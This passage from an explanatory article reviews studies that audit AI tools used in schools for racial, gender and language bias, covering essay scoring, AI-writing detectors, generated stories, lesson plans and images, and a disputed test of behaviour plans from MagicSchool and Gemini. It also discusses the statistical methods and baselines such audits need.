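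Squeezing of that strength would more than explain the ETS result. The raters put Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average, and GPT-4o put them 0.4 above it. If GPT-4o's scores had risen by only 0.37 for each extra point from the raters, these students would have been only about 0.2 above. Squeezing should also produce smaller gaps between human and GPT-4o scores for groups with lower human averages, but the gaps for the other three groups were all about the same. Unless the raters had scored those three groups similarly, something else probably affected the scores. Johnson and Zhang say they do not know the cause.

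### Do the findings on race conflict?

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* mentions a separate, unnamed study in which AI tools gave lower essay scores to Black students than to Asian students. The description fits *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o scored about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Black students scored lower than Asian and Pacific Islander students (Cohen's *d* = 0.71).

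This result is compatible with the ETS finding because the two studies measured different things. The 0.71 compares GPT-4o's scores for two groups, while the ETS penalty compares GPT-4o's scores with the raters' scores for the same group. Asian American students can therefore get the highest marks from GPT-4o and still lose the most relative to the raters' scores. The raters had also scored Black students lower than Asian students, so GPT-4o may have reproduced a gap without adding to it. Burleigh and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the gap reflects biased rating or real differences in performance, so "bias" is too strong a word for this result.

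The studies differ on how far GPT-4o's scores were from the human raters' scores. Burleigh and colleagues found small or negligible differences for every group, and no significant difference for Asian and Pacific Islander students. Their prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that usually receive it, while Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no graded examples. The examples may have removed most of the harshness, including the extra penalty, though the two studies also used different essays. Neither study reports comparing groups among essays with the same human score, so neither shows that GPT-4o marks equal work differently by race.

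Even the direction of the error varies between systems. According to The Hechinger Report, an older ETS program called e-rater tended to give writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did.

### English learners

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders, using a rubric and five scored examples. Before the researchers controlled for the human score, the models' errors in the total score did not differ significantly between English learners and other pupils. Afterward, whether a pupil was an English learner explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in error, which was significant for all three models. An older scoring program, PEG, made significantly larger errors for English learners before this adjustment but not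 after it.

The models' remaining difference is small, and a share of variation has no direction, so it does not show whether English learners got marks that were too high or too low. Huang and Wilson also report agreement with the raters as *quadratic weighted kappa*, the usual measure in essay scoring. Let *Oᵢⱼ* be the number of essays with human score *i* and model score *j*, and let *Eᵢⱼ* be the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Then

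κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*Oᵢⱼ* / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*Eᵢⱼ*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other pupils. But kappa also falls when a group's scores lie close together, because chance would then produce only small disagreements. A lower kappa is therefore weak evidence of worse scoring.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, ran a much larger test on adults' writing, using 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. The scorer was a version of Google's Gemma 3 that Gayed had trained on 480 other scored essays. The human scores were available only as three bands: low, medium and high. Within every band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points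 higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain this pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly equal numbers, yet the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high. The width of the bands might explain it. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and 61% of German speakers reached it, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers. If the German speakers in that band were mostly near 5 and the Japanese speakers mostly near 4, an accurate model would also score the German speakers higher. Gayed leaves open whether the difference is bias or real quality. Comparing the model's scores with the raters' original scores, which use half-point steps, would largely settle the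 question.

A model might also mark English learners differently because it recognises them as learners. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether the writers of 5,592 PERSUADE essays were native speakers, and had it score the essays in separate sessions. When GPT-4o guessed correctly, its scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, but when it guessed wrongly or was uncertain, its errors were 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Gender made little difference.

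This doesn't show that recognition caused the errors, because the guess was not part of the scoring session. An essay with many learner's mistakes may be both easy to identify and hard to score. GPT-4o's guesses had an average accuracy of 82%, but always guessing "native" would have been right more often, because nine in ten of the writers were native speakers.

Models may be harsher on some criteria than on others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska found in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) that models often scored grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did. This would lower English learners' marks the most if they make more of these mistakes. A teacher who wants to judge a learner's argument could ask for separate marks and leave out the one for grammar.

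### When the raters are biased

All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. If raters score one group's essays half a point too low, a model that copies them will show no error, and a model that scores fairly will seem half a point too generous to that group. Agreement with raters therefore does not prove that a model is fair. Hiding the writers' race, as the raters' instructions for PERSUADE did, prevents raters from reacting to a label or a name, but they can still react to dialect or style.

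Raters can also reward things that aren't in the rubric. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, the correlation with essay length was 0.73 for human scores and 0.42 for the typical model's scores. Rangel and Davalos built a formula that used only essay length and set its cut-off points with 100 scored essays. Although the formula couldn't assess an essay's argument, it agreed with the raters better than any of the 18 open-weight models did. Its kappa was 0.69, while the best model reached 0.60 without such calibration. Longer essays often contain more argument, so the raters may have been right to score them higher.

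The models scored the longest fifth of essays 0.78 points lower than the raters did, and the shortest fifth 0.52 points higher. A group that writes longer essays would therefore seem to be penalized, and an auditor could not tell from the human scores alone whether the models scored its essays too low or the raters scored them too high. Among the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with the raters at a kappa of 0.75, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. That figure comes from only 50 essays, and Rangel and Davalos did not compare groups of students.

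A second rater gives some idea of how reliable the human scores are. Huang and Wilson had a second rater for 57 of their essays, and the two raters disagreed more when scoring the development of ideas in English learners' essays than in other pupils' essays. But two raters with the same training can share a bias, so agreement between them would not show that their scores are unbiased. Experiments that add an identity cue to the same essay avoid this problem because they don't need a correct score.

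### A developer's own test

Another way to avoid biased raters is to compare the model's estimates with a different measure of ability. UPchieve, an American non-profit that offers free online tutoring, did this before it launched a tool that forecasts students' results. UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* describes using GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to estimate students' scores on a standardised test from transcripts of 66 maths tutoring sessions. The students had taken the test within a week of the session. Neither model's error differed significantly between racial groups.

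Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* reports that the developers had expected serious problems, but the head of product said they "couldn't find any blatant racism". They did find that the models tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at maths. Both models' estimates were least favourable to Asian students. UPchieve suggests that a culture of modesty might explain this, but it did not test the idea. A simpler possible explanation is that the models' estimates bunched around the average. If the Asian students had the highest real scores, as in the ETS study, this alone could have produced the gap.

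The test was too small to show much about fairness. The reported statistics imply that the analysis of GPT-4 Turbo used 46 sessions from five groups, or about nine per group. A study comparing two groups of nine students has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Most of the effects in the experiments on explanations and feedback were far smaller. UPchieve acknowledges the low statistical power and calls its results "indicative and inspirational rather than definitive".

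It also suggests a better method, an *equivalence test*. The auditor decides how large a gap would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit were 0.2 standard deviations and the groups truly did not differ, the test would need about 430 students per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger gap. A developer is well placed to collect such data because it has real sessions that outsiders can't see. But it also has an interest in launching its product, so a null result is more convincing if the developer fixes the limit in advance and lets outsiders check the analysis.

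### Detectors that mistake people for machines

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. They are easier to audit than graders, because an essay written before chatbots existed is known to be written by a person. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on TOEFL essays by non-native speakers and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but were almost perfect on the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

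The likely reason is *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, but a learner with a small vocabulary also writes predictable sentences. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. A learner could therefore avoid a false accusation by rewriting an essay with ChatGPT, which is the kind of use the detectors are meant to catch.

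Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, disputed that the problem was general. It reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is again a developer's own result, and many homework answers are shorter than 300 words. The paper also notes anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text. A student accused of using AI has little evidence to check, because a detector gives only a verdict and a probability, while plagiarism software can point to the copied source.

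Later evidence suggests that the bias depends on the detector. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* tested three detectors on abstracts that researchers had written and AI had then improved. GPTZero gave non-native authors an average AI probability of 45% and native authors 31%. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT gave non-native authors slightly lower averages than native ones. Because AI had edited all the abstracts, a high score was not simply a false alarm.

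Non-native and native authors may also write about different subjects or follow different conventions. *Style as a Confound* (2026) therefore compares each author's original text with a linguistically edited version. The author and content stay the same, so a change in the detector's score would have to come from the editing.

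## Counts and close reading of generated stories, lessons and images

When a teacher asks a chatbot for a story about a bear that goes to the river, she doesn't specify any character's gender or race, so those details come from the model. There is also no human score to check the story against. To audit open-ended output like this, researchers generate many texts from neutral prompts, extract the characters and their traits, count who appears and in what roles, and note who is missing.

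### Counting animals in 23,800 stories

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. They used seven animals and four destinations (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store) and ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures per model, producing 23,800 stories of up to three sentences. The prompt never gave the animal's gender, so any "he" or "she" came from the model.

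A pronoun in a story about a bear may refer to another character, such as a farmer, so Finkley and colleagues used *coreference resolution*, in which a program works out which words refer to the same character. They sorted the animals into male, female, neutral (almost always "it") and ungendered (the story only repeats a phrase such as "the bear").

They also labelled 200 stories by hand to measure the program's errors, and found it was right 95% of the time. *Recall* is the share of a group's real members that a program finds, and *precision* is the share of its labels for that group that are correct. Recall was 100% for both male and female characters. Precision was 100% for male characters but 80% for female characters, so one "female" label in five was wrong. If that rate held across the full count, about 100 of the 513 characters labelled female were not female, and the true female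 share was 1.7% instead of 2.2%.

Errors in a common group can also distort the count of a rare one. The hand check found no mistakes among 50 stories labelled male, but the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, about 560 of the 9,673 male labels would be wrong, which is more than the total number of female characters counted. An error rate that high is unlikely with pronouns this simple, but an auditor who studies a rare group needs to check more than 50 stories per category by hand.

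| Who wrote the stories | Female (%) | Male (%) | Neutral or ungendered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 62.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 40.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7 | 62.7 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
| All six models | 2.2 | 40.6 | 57.2 |
| All six models, river only | 2.8 | 31.6 | 65.6 |
| People, river only | 13.4 | 39.8 | 46.7 |

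When a model gave the animal a gender, it chose male 95% of the time. Of 3,400 bears, eight were female. Temperature and destination made little difference. GPT-5.1 wrote far more male animals than the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily more balanced.

### Did avoiding gender remove the female characters?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that the lack of female animals is a side effect of an attempt at fairness. They think developers have trained models to stay neutral when gender is unclear, so the models write "it" where a person might have written "she", yet still often use "he". The researchers have no inside evidence for this. "We can only poke at them from the outside", Walsh says in a University of Washington announcement (2026).

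The results for individual animals fit the hypothesis. Birds and cats were the animals people were most likely to make female. In the river stories, the models left 99% of birds and 89% of cats neutral or ungendered, compared with 64% and 53% in people's stories. The models usually made dogs male, and left them neutral or ungendered less often than people did. The models therefore seem to avoid gendering mostly the animals that might otherwise have been female.

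The comparison between models gives less support to the idea that neutral characters were taking the place of female ones. If they were, the models with the fewest neutral characters should have the most female ones. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, which had the fewest neutral characters, made fewer than 2% of their animals female, while Olmo 3, which had the most, made 3.2% female. The additional gendered characters in the less neutral models were male. The models may also have learned to call birds "it" from ordinary text rather than from fairness training.

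The best test would be to give the same prompts to one model before and after its training on human preferences. If the hypothesis is right, the share of "she" should fall and the share of "it" should rise. If the earlier version already writes almost no female animals, the cause lies in the text it learned from. Outsiders could try this on Olmo 3, which is open source, but the result would not establish the cause in GPT-5.1. OpenAI would have to run the comparison on that model or publish what it told its raters to prefer.

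### The same count against different baselines

Whether 2% is too low, and by how much, depends on the baseline. One way to express the gap is the *representation ratio*, which *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) defines as a group's share of the characters divided by its share in the baseline, so a ratio of 1 means the two match. The baselines contain very different amounts of neutral language, so it is simplest to look only at animals with a gender. Of these, 5% were female (8% in the river stories).

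| Baseline | Female share of gendered characters | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.10 |
| Published picture books | 32% | 0.16 |
| People finishing the same river story | 25% | 0.32 |

For most animals, comparing stories with the real population gives about the same result as comparing them with equal shares of males and females, but for people at work the results may differ. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, stories with the same proportion match the population but look badly skewed against equal shares.

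The figure for books comes from *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), in which the data-journalism site The Pudding analyzed more than 800 animals in about 300 popular picture books. Of the animals, 66.1% were "he" and 31.3% were "she". The books are spread evenly over the decades since 1950, so many are old. The Pudding also ran the survey in which 1,327 people finished the river story. Most were its own readers, who may think about gender more than the average storyteller.

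Male animals, however, make up 66% of the characters in the books but only 41% in the models' stories, and on the river prompt the models wrote a smaller share of male animals than people did (32% against 40%). A developer could truthfully report that its models' stories are less male-dominated than published books, even though a child who hears those stories will meet almost no female animals.

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a model exaggerates the bias in human writing, an auditor has to compare its output with human writing. To show that a class will rarely meet a female character, an auditor would do better to compare the output with equal shares of males and females, because a model that copied the picture books perfectly would still produce two males for every female. The gender gap in twentieth-century children's books was wider among animals than among humans,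 according to research described in Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011). The researchers suggested that publishers had used animals in a failed attempt to avoid gender.

### Who helps and who needs help

Counting who appears in a story can miss what the characters do. Shieh and colleagues therefore compared prompts for a story about ordinary American students with prompts for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. They collected 500,000 stories about school, work and relationships from five models between August and November 2023, so the results describe models from that period.

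The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples to extract the names and pronouns, which it did with precision of about 98% and recall of 97% to 99%. They then estimated race from first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters. Since 72.3% of the voters named Maria are Latino, each Maria added 0.723 to the Latino count and the remaining 0.277 to other groups. This avoids assigning every Maria to one category, but a fictional character has no race beyond what the text gives her, so the method still measures what a name suggests to an American reader.

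In the neutral stories, white characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the US population. The star-and-struggler stories about school were more lopsided:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
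| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

In Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024), co-author Faye-Marie Vassel describes Sarah as the saviour of students such as Jamal and Carlos, who almost always lack agency. The counts support the general pattern, although Sarah was also the struggling student in nearly 6,000 stories.

In the study's most striking result, Claude 2.0 was about 1,300 times more likely to portray a Latino boy as struggling than as the star. A ratio that large is unstable because its denominator must be close to zero. If 2,600 Latino boys struggled and two were stars, the ratio would be 1,300, and one more star would cut it to about 870. The counts for each name are easier to interpret.

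Newer models' output still differs by gender and ethnicity, but none of the later studies described here repeats the star-and-struggler prompt, so they do not show whether models still write Jamal as the struggling student whom Sarah helps. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about people in 25 groups of occupations. The disparity for gender was only about 2%, but those for ethnicity, and for ethnicity and gender combined, exceeded 10%. One possible reason is that developers have worked hardest on the bias that auditors test most often.

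*Insidious by Design* (2026) compares stories that four chatbots wrote about named characters. Characters with Black African names repeatedly lived in townships or on the edges of cities. The stories also varied with the user's account. One chatbot had earlier put a character named Sioux McKenna in a romantic story, but when the researcher of that name logged in as herself, it made the character a higher-education researcher. This is a reason to repeat story audits through ordinary accounts.

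### Traits, plots and what readers notice

Traits are harder to extract than pronouns. In *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), two people listed the main characters' traits in 1,000 of 5,531 bedtime stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest. Traits related to appearance were 55% more common when the prompt asked for a girl than when it asked for a boy. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, the two people's lists scored 84.5 against each other, and GPT-4o's scored 75.5 against theirs. These scores suggest that GPT-4o's lists are usable, but they are not error rates and do not show whether GPT-4o misses different traits for girls than for boys.

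Counting words from a fixed list takes less work. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, did this for 62,873 stories by 16 models, changing only whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as taking charge, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and closeness to others. The agency gap is small for any one child, at 2.7 words per thousand, or about two extra words in every five 150-word stories. The differences were not always smaller in newer models. The ratio of agency words to warmth words was 16% higher for sons overall and 49% higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest estimate for any model.

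Three people also read 50 matched pairs of these stories and mostly agreed on which story in each pair showed more agency, warmth or ability. Their judgements matched the word counts fairly well for warmth (a correlation of 0.67), weakly for agency (0.25) and hardly at all for ability (0.04). A hero can solve a problem without the story using any word on the "ability" list. An AI judge's agreement with the readers was low on every trait with enough data. The large study is therefore good evidence about vocabulary but weaker evidence about what the characters do.

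Very high agreement can also mislead when it is based on only a few texts. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, had GPT-4o extract groups and the words attached to them from AI-generated lessons for tutors. They then calculated bias scores from GPT-4o's words and from words that people had picked. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, but there were only four texts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to nearly 1.

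One of their lessons shows what reading adds to a score. It profiles successful students from several countries, so it would score well on a count of who appears. But it credits Sarah Thompson, the American, with independence, creativity and leadership, and Li Wei, from China, with discipline, precision and commitment. Shieh and colleagues found a stranger case by reading a story by Claude 2.0, in which a count would record only that a character named Maria needed help. Her tutor is John, the star of his Spanish class, although Maria has just moved from Mexico and her native language is Spanish.

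Reading can also reveal a bias in plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, used GPT-4o mini to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The plot rarely changed between countries. Someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition. The symbols did change, so a tally of names and places would have shown plenty of variety and missed the repeated plot.

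Close reading also requires readers who know the material. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), teachers in Hawaiʻi noticed that AI tools mixed up parts of different traditional stories and left out the ʻokina, a letter in Hawaiian. An auditor who did not know the stories would have missed the mix-up. Because close reading covers few texts and depends on who reads them, it is better at finding a problem than at measuring how common it is.

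### Lesson plans and history

Lesson plans have few characters to count, so auditors code the activities instead. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2024 for plans covering all 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics course. They sorted 2,230 activities in 310 plans on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a lesson only mentions a figure such as Rosa Parks. At the second, it adds a group's history without changing the main story. At the third, it presents events as that group experienced them, and at the fourth, it has students act on a social problem.

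They found no multicultural content in 94% of the activities. Nearly all the rest were at the second level. One reached the third, and none reached the fourth. Gemini also produced no plans for seven standards, including some on elections and political protest, so an audit of only the finished plans would have missed that gap.

The 94% figure depends on what is counted. Only 5% of Copilot's activities had multicultural content, but 23% of its lessons had some, according to Education Week (2025). The figure for lessons is higher because a lesson counts if it has even one relevant activity. A parent who wants to know whether a class will ever hear about a group needs the figure for lessons, while the figure for activities is a better guide to how much time the group gets.

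The study also lacks a human baseline. Some of the standards cover topics such as the structure of state government, where many teachers would not expect multicultural content in every activity. Trust and colleagues cite earlier research that found civics materials from an online marketplace for teachers also tended to ignore marginalised groups. Without human-written plans coded on the same scale, nobody can tell whether the chatbots did worse than the materials they might replace.

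Asking for diverse content helps, but it may take repeated prompting. Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025), in *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?*, used ChatGPT-4 to plan lessons on the Space Race and concluded that teachers must keep prompting for multicultural information and add their own knowledge. *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025) reports experts' scores for AI-generated science and arts plans that were meant to be culturally responsive. The plans averaged 4.0 for fitting the curriculum but only 2.0 for affirming diverse identities. The four scores behind the 2.0 were 1, 2, 4 and 1, so one plan or judgement was very different from the others.

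### Images

An image has no pronouns or names, so software has to estimate gender and skin tone from the picture. Lighting alone can shift a face's measured skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a standard set of skin tones. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, therefore corrected the colours and measured only the skin of the face. The study used 3,200 images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 generated from four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic".

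In each model's images, more than 96% of the people looked white. The representation ratio is about 1.6 against the US population and would be much higher against the world's. Gemini's images skewed towards women and GPT's towards men, so an auditor who pooled them could have reported a rough gender balance that neither model had.

These prompts do not show whom a model draws when a teacher asks for a scientist or a nurse. Balestri cites earlier audits in which generated surgeons and scientists were white and male more often than real ones. Published pictures would make a poor baseline for medical illustrations. Balestri also cites studies of clinical image banks in which dark skin was either missing or appeared mainly in pictures of disease. A model that matched those collections would give medical students few chances to see healthy dark skin.

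## Tests of AI products used in schools and the rules on testing

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers sent their own prompts straight to a model, so the results show little about what a finished product adds. A teacher using such a product may not write a prompt at all. In MagicSchool, a collection of AI tools for teachers, a teacher who wants a plan for a disruptive pupil can choose "Behavior Intervention Suggestions" and fill in a form, which the company's software turns into a request to a language model.

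### What surrounds the model

A product's template can introduce a bias that the model would not show on a neutral request. The phrase "the student's needs" may have skewed the feedback in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, and a company's template could contain a phrase like it without any teacher seeing it.

Default settings matter too. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at the non-profit Common Sense Media, gives the example of tools that simplify texts for struggling readers. A pupil who gets only the easier version all year won't progress towards the texts her classmates read, however good the model is at simplifying.

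Filters and extra instructions can also make one product behave in different ways. Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12*, a January 2026 assessment of Google's chatbot for schools, found that the chatbot was the consumer version with features added to comply with school privacy laws. Accounts that a school marks as under 18 get some content filters. Teachers can add their own instructions by creating a "Gem", but students can return to the standard chatbot at any time. An audit of a teacher's account may therefore not describe what students see.

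Companies can also change a product's model without changing anything on the screen. MagicSchool sends requests to models from several developers and can switch if one of them shows "undesirable patterns". This is a sensible way to fix a problem, but it can mislead an auditor. Suppose one model recommends positive reinforcement in 90% of its plans and another in 60%, whatever the pupil's name. If an auditor runs all the white-coded names on Monday and all the Black-coded ones on Tuesday, and the company switches models overnight, the results will show a 30-point racial gap that neither model has. Alternating white-coded and Black-coded names would prevent this.

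### The behaviour-plan test

On 6 August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) released an assessment of four AI assistants for teachers: MagicSchool, Curipod, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant and the Gemini assistant in Google Classroom. It rated the whole category "moderate risk". One of its tests led to a dispute with two of the companies.

The testers used MagicSchool's behaviour tool and a Google Classroom shortcut to Gemini labelled "Generate behavior intervention strategies". As Chalkbeat describes it, they asked for a plan for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same request 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names, half of them male and half female in each group. Chalkbeat quotes Gemini's wording for three of the names:

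| Name | Response to aggression | Positive reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Annie | "consistent non-escalating responses" | "consistent positive reinforcement" |
| Lakeesha | "immediate" responses | for "desired behaviors" |
| Kareem | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Kareem's plan had the teacher only define expectations clearly and teach "replacement behaviors". Common Sense Media also found differences between the two groups in MagicSchool's plans. Torney told Prothero that the plans for Black-coded names had looked "pretty good" one at a time. He said the differences appeared only when he compared the whole groups, which a teacher who asks for one plan cannot do.

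Torney said that companies should consider removing behaviour-plan tools until they could improve them. After Chalkbeat asked Google about the findings, the company turned off the shortcut to do more testing, which it told Education Week was a precaution. Both Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the results. MagicSchool added that it tells users not to enter students' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media to improve how it detects bias.

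### What the test could detect

There is no single correct behaviour plan, so the result depends on how the testers judged the plans. The quoted examples don't clearly support Chalkbeat's description of the recommendations for Black-coded names as "more punitive". None of them includes a punishment, and teaching replacement behaviours, such as asking for a break instead of hitting someone, is a standard technique. The clearest fault is that Kareem's teacher gets less help than Annie's, which a test for harsh language alone would miss.

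Three examples also can't show how often the differences occurred. The press reports and the web summary, Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, give no counts, scoring rules or significance tests. A reader would need that information, and preferably the plans themselves, to tell whether Annie's plan was typical.

With 50 plans per group, the test was likely to detect only a fairly large difference. Suppose 80% of the plans for white-coded names recommend positive reinforcement. The share for Black-coded names would have to be about 54% or lower for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the testers compared only the girls' names, with 25 plans in each group, that share would have to be about 43% or lower. It is unclear from Chalkbeat's account whether each tool produced 100 plans or the two tools produced 100 between them. If they shared the total, the 43% figure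 applies to each tool even with boys and girls combined.

The sample was also narrow, and more runs would not fix that. Every request described the same kind of pupil, so the pattern might not hold for pupils who are withdrawn or often absent. If the 50 runs in each group used only a few names, the results may reflect something about those names other than race.

Another risk is that anyone who reads two piles of 50 plans, knowing which is which, will probably find some difference between them. A blind test would be more convincing. The auditor could remove the names and pronouns, shuffle the plans and ask a teacher to guess which group each came from. By chance, the teacher would get about 50 of the 100 right, and 61 or more would be statistically significant. A score that high would show that the plans differ, but not which pupils got the worse ones.

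### What a fair replication would need

The companies' statements are weak evidence against the finding. Neither Chalkbeat nor Prothero reports how many plans the companies generated, which names they used or how they compared the results. If the true shares of plans recommending positive reinforcement were 80% for one group and 68% for the other, the gap would matter to many pupils, but a repeat test with 50 plans per group would miss it about seven times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 200 plans per group. The companies may also have tested a newer model or scored the plans differently.

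Still, the finding may be partly or wholly due to chance. In the essay-feedback study, names had smaller and less consistent effects than stated identities, so a large effect of names on behaviour plans would be somewhat surprising.

A fair replication would start with the original requests and names, entered through ordinary teachers' accounts. The testers and the company would agree beforehand on what to count, such as whether a plan explains how to calm the pupil down, whether it recommends sending the pupil out of class, and how many specific steps it gives the teacher. Teachers who didn't know the names would score the plans. The testers would alternate between the groups of names, and the company would record which model wrote each plan. They would also add a version with no name, because a gap between the plans for Annie and Kareem doesn't show which of them the tool treats unusually.

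The replication should then go beyond the original by using many names and several descriptions of pupils. To show that its tool is fair, the company also needs an equivalence test like the one UPchieve suggested.

Google removed the shortcut, which protected pupils if the finding was right but also made it harder for outsiders to replicate the test exactly. A teacher can still type a similar request into Gemini, but that would not test the template behind the shortcut.

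MagicSchool could object that the test broke its rules, since every teacher who uses the service agrees not to enter names. If teachers always complied, the difference would disappear. But a busy teacher may paste in notes that contain a name, so an auditor can reasonably test what happens then. The company could reduce this risk by automatically removing names before a request reaches the model, though other clues to identity would remain, such as a mention that the pupil is learning English.

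### Gemini for schools, and what companies test themselves

Common Sense Media's January 2026 assessment of Gemini for schools rated the product "high risk" overall and "moderate risk" on fairness. The fairness findings cover lesson materials and images but do not include a new comparison between names, so they neither support nor weaken the earlier result.

In one test, a teacher's request for fifth-grade fraction problems with "an african context" produced problems that were all set in villages. A lesson on the California missions told the story mainly from the Spanish side, with too little about Indigenous people. Images showed people of colour in lower-status jobs or rural settings, and Indigenous people playing drums around a fire, even when the testers had asked for diversity. But when the testers put an obvious stereotype to the chatbot, it explained what was wrong with the stereotype.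 A product can evidently pass that kind of test and still write subtler stereotypes into a worksheet.

These examples show that the problems can occur, but without rates they do not show how often a teacher would encounter them. They are also not compared with the ordinary version of Gemini or with textbooks, and many published worksheets may have the same fault.

The assessment also criticises Gemini for treating pupils too much alike. A sixth-grader and a high-school senior got the same answers, written on average at an eleventh-grade level. Many younger pupils can't read answers at that level, although the answers would count as fair by the standard of identical treatment. Gemini also drafted special-education plans and school-removal notices without the information they need. This may be a bigger danger than biased wording, because a notice based on guesswork can harm any pupil.

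MagicSchool says it checks for bias through expert review and automated tests, and has built its own system to flag and improve outputs, including behaviour plans. It also adds warnings and review steps to sensitive tools. Its account includes no sample sizes, error rates or results. Google told reporters it uses "rigorous testing and monitoring" but gave no figures. UPchieve, the tutoring organisation whose test used 66 sessions, is a much smaller operation but published far more about its testing.

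Warnings are also a doubtful remedy for this kind of bias. A reminder to check a plan for bias may help a teacher notice an insulting phrase, but it can't help her notice that Kareem's plan is shorter than the one she would have got for Annie.

### Rules in England and the European Union

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out what AI products for schools in England should do. The department published the guidance in January 2025 and updated it on 19 January 2026, adding standards on mental health, manipulation, and pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development. The guidance is mainly for companies that develop or supply the products, though schools can use it when choosing what to buy.

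The standards on design and testing call for "sufficient testing with a diverse and realistic range of potential users" and for companies to test new versions for safety before releasing them. But they set no test for bias. The list of related regulation mentions bias in a reference to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator. The list also includes the Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination, and the duty of public bodies to consider how to eliminate discrimination.

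"Sufficient" is vague, and testing with diverse users would not necessarily reveal the kind of difference Common Sense Media reported. A company could invite teachers from many backgrounds to try a behaviour tool, and each might be satisfied with a plan that looked good on its own. To find the difference, testers need to submit the same request under different names and compare the plans.

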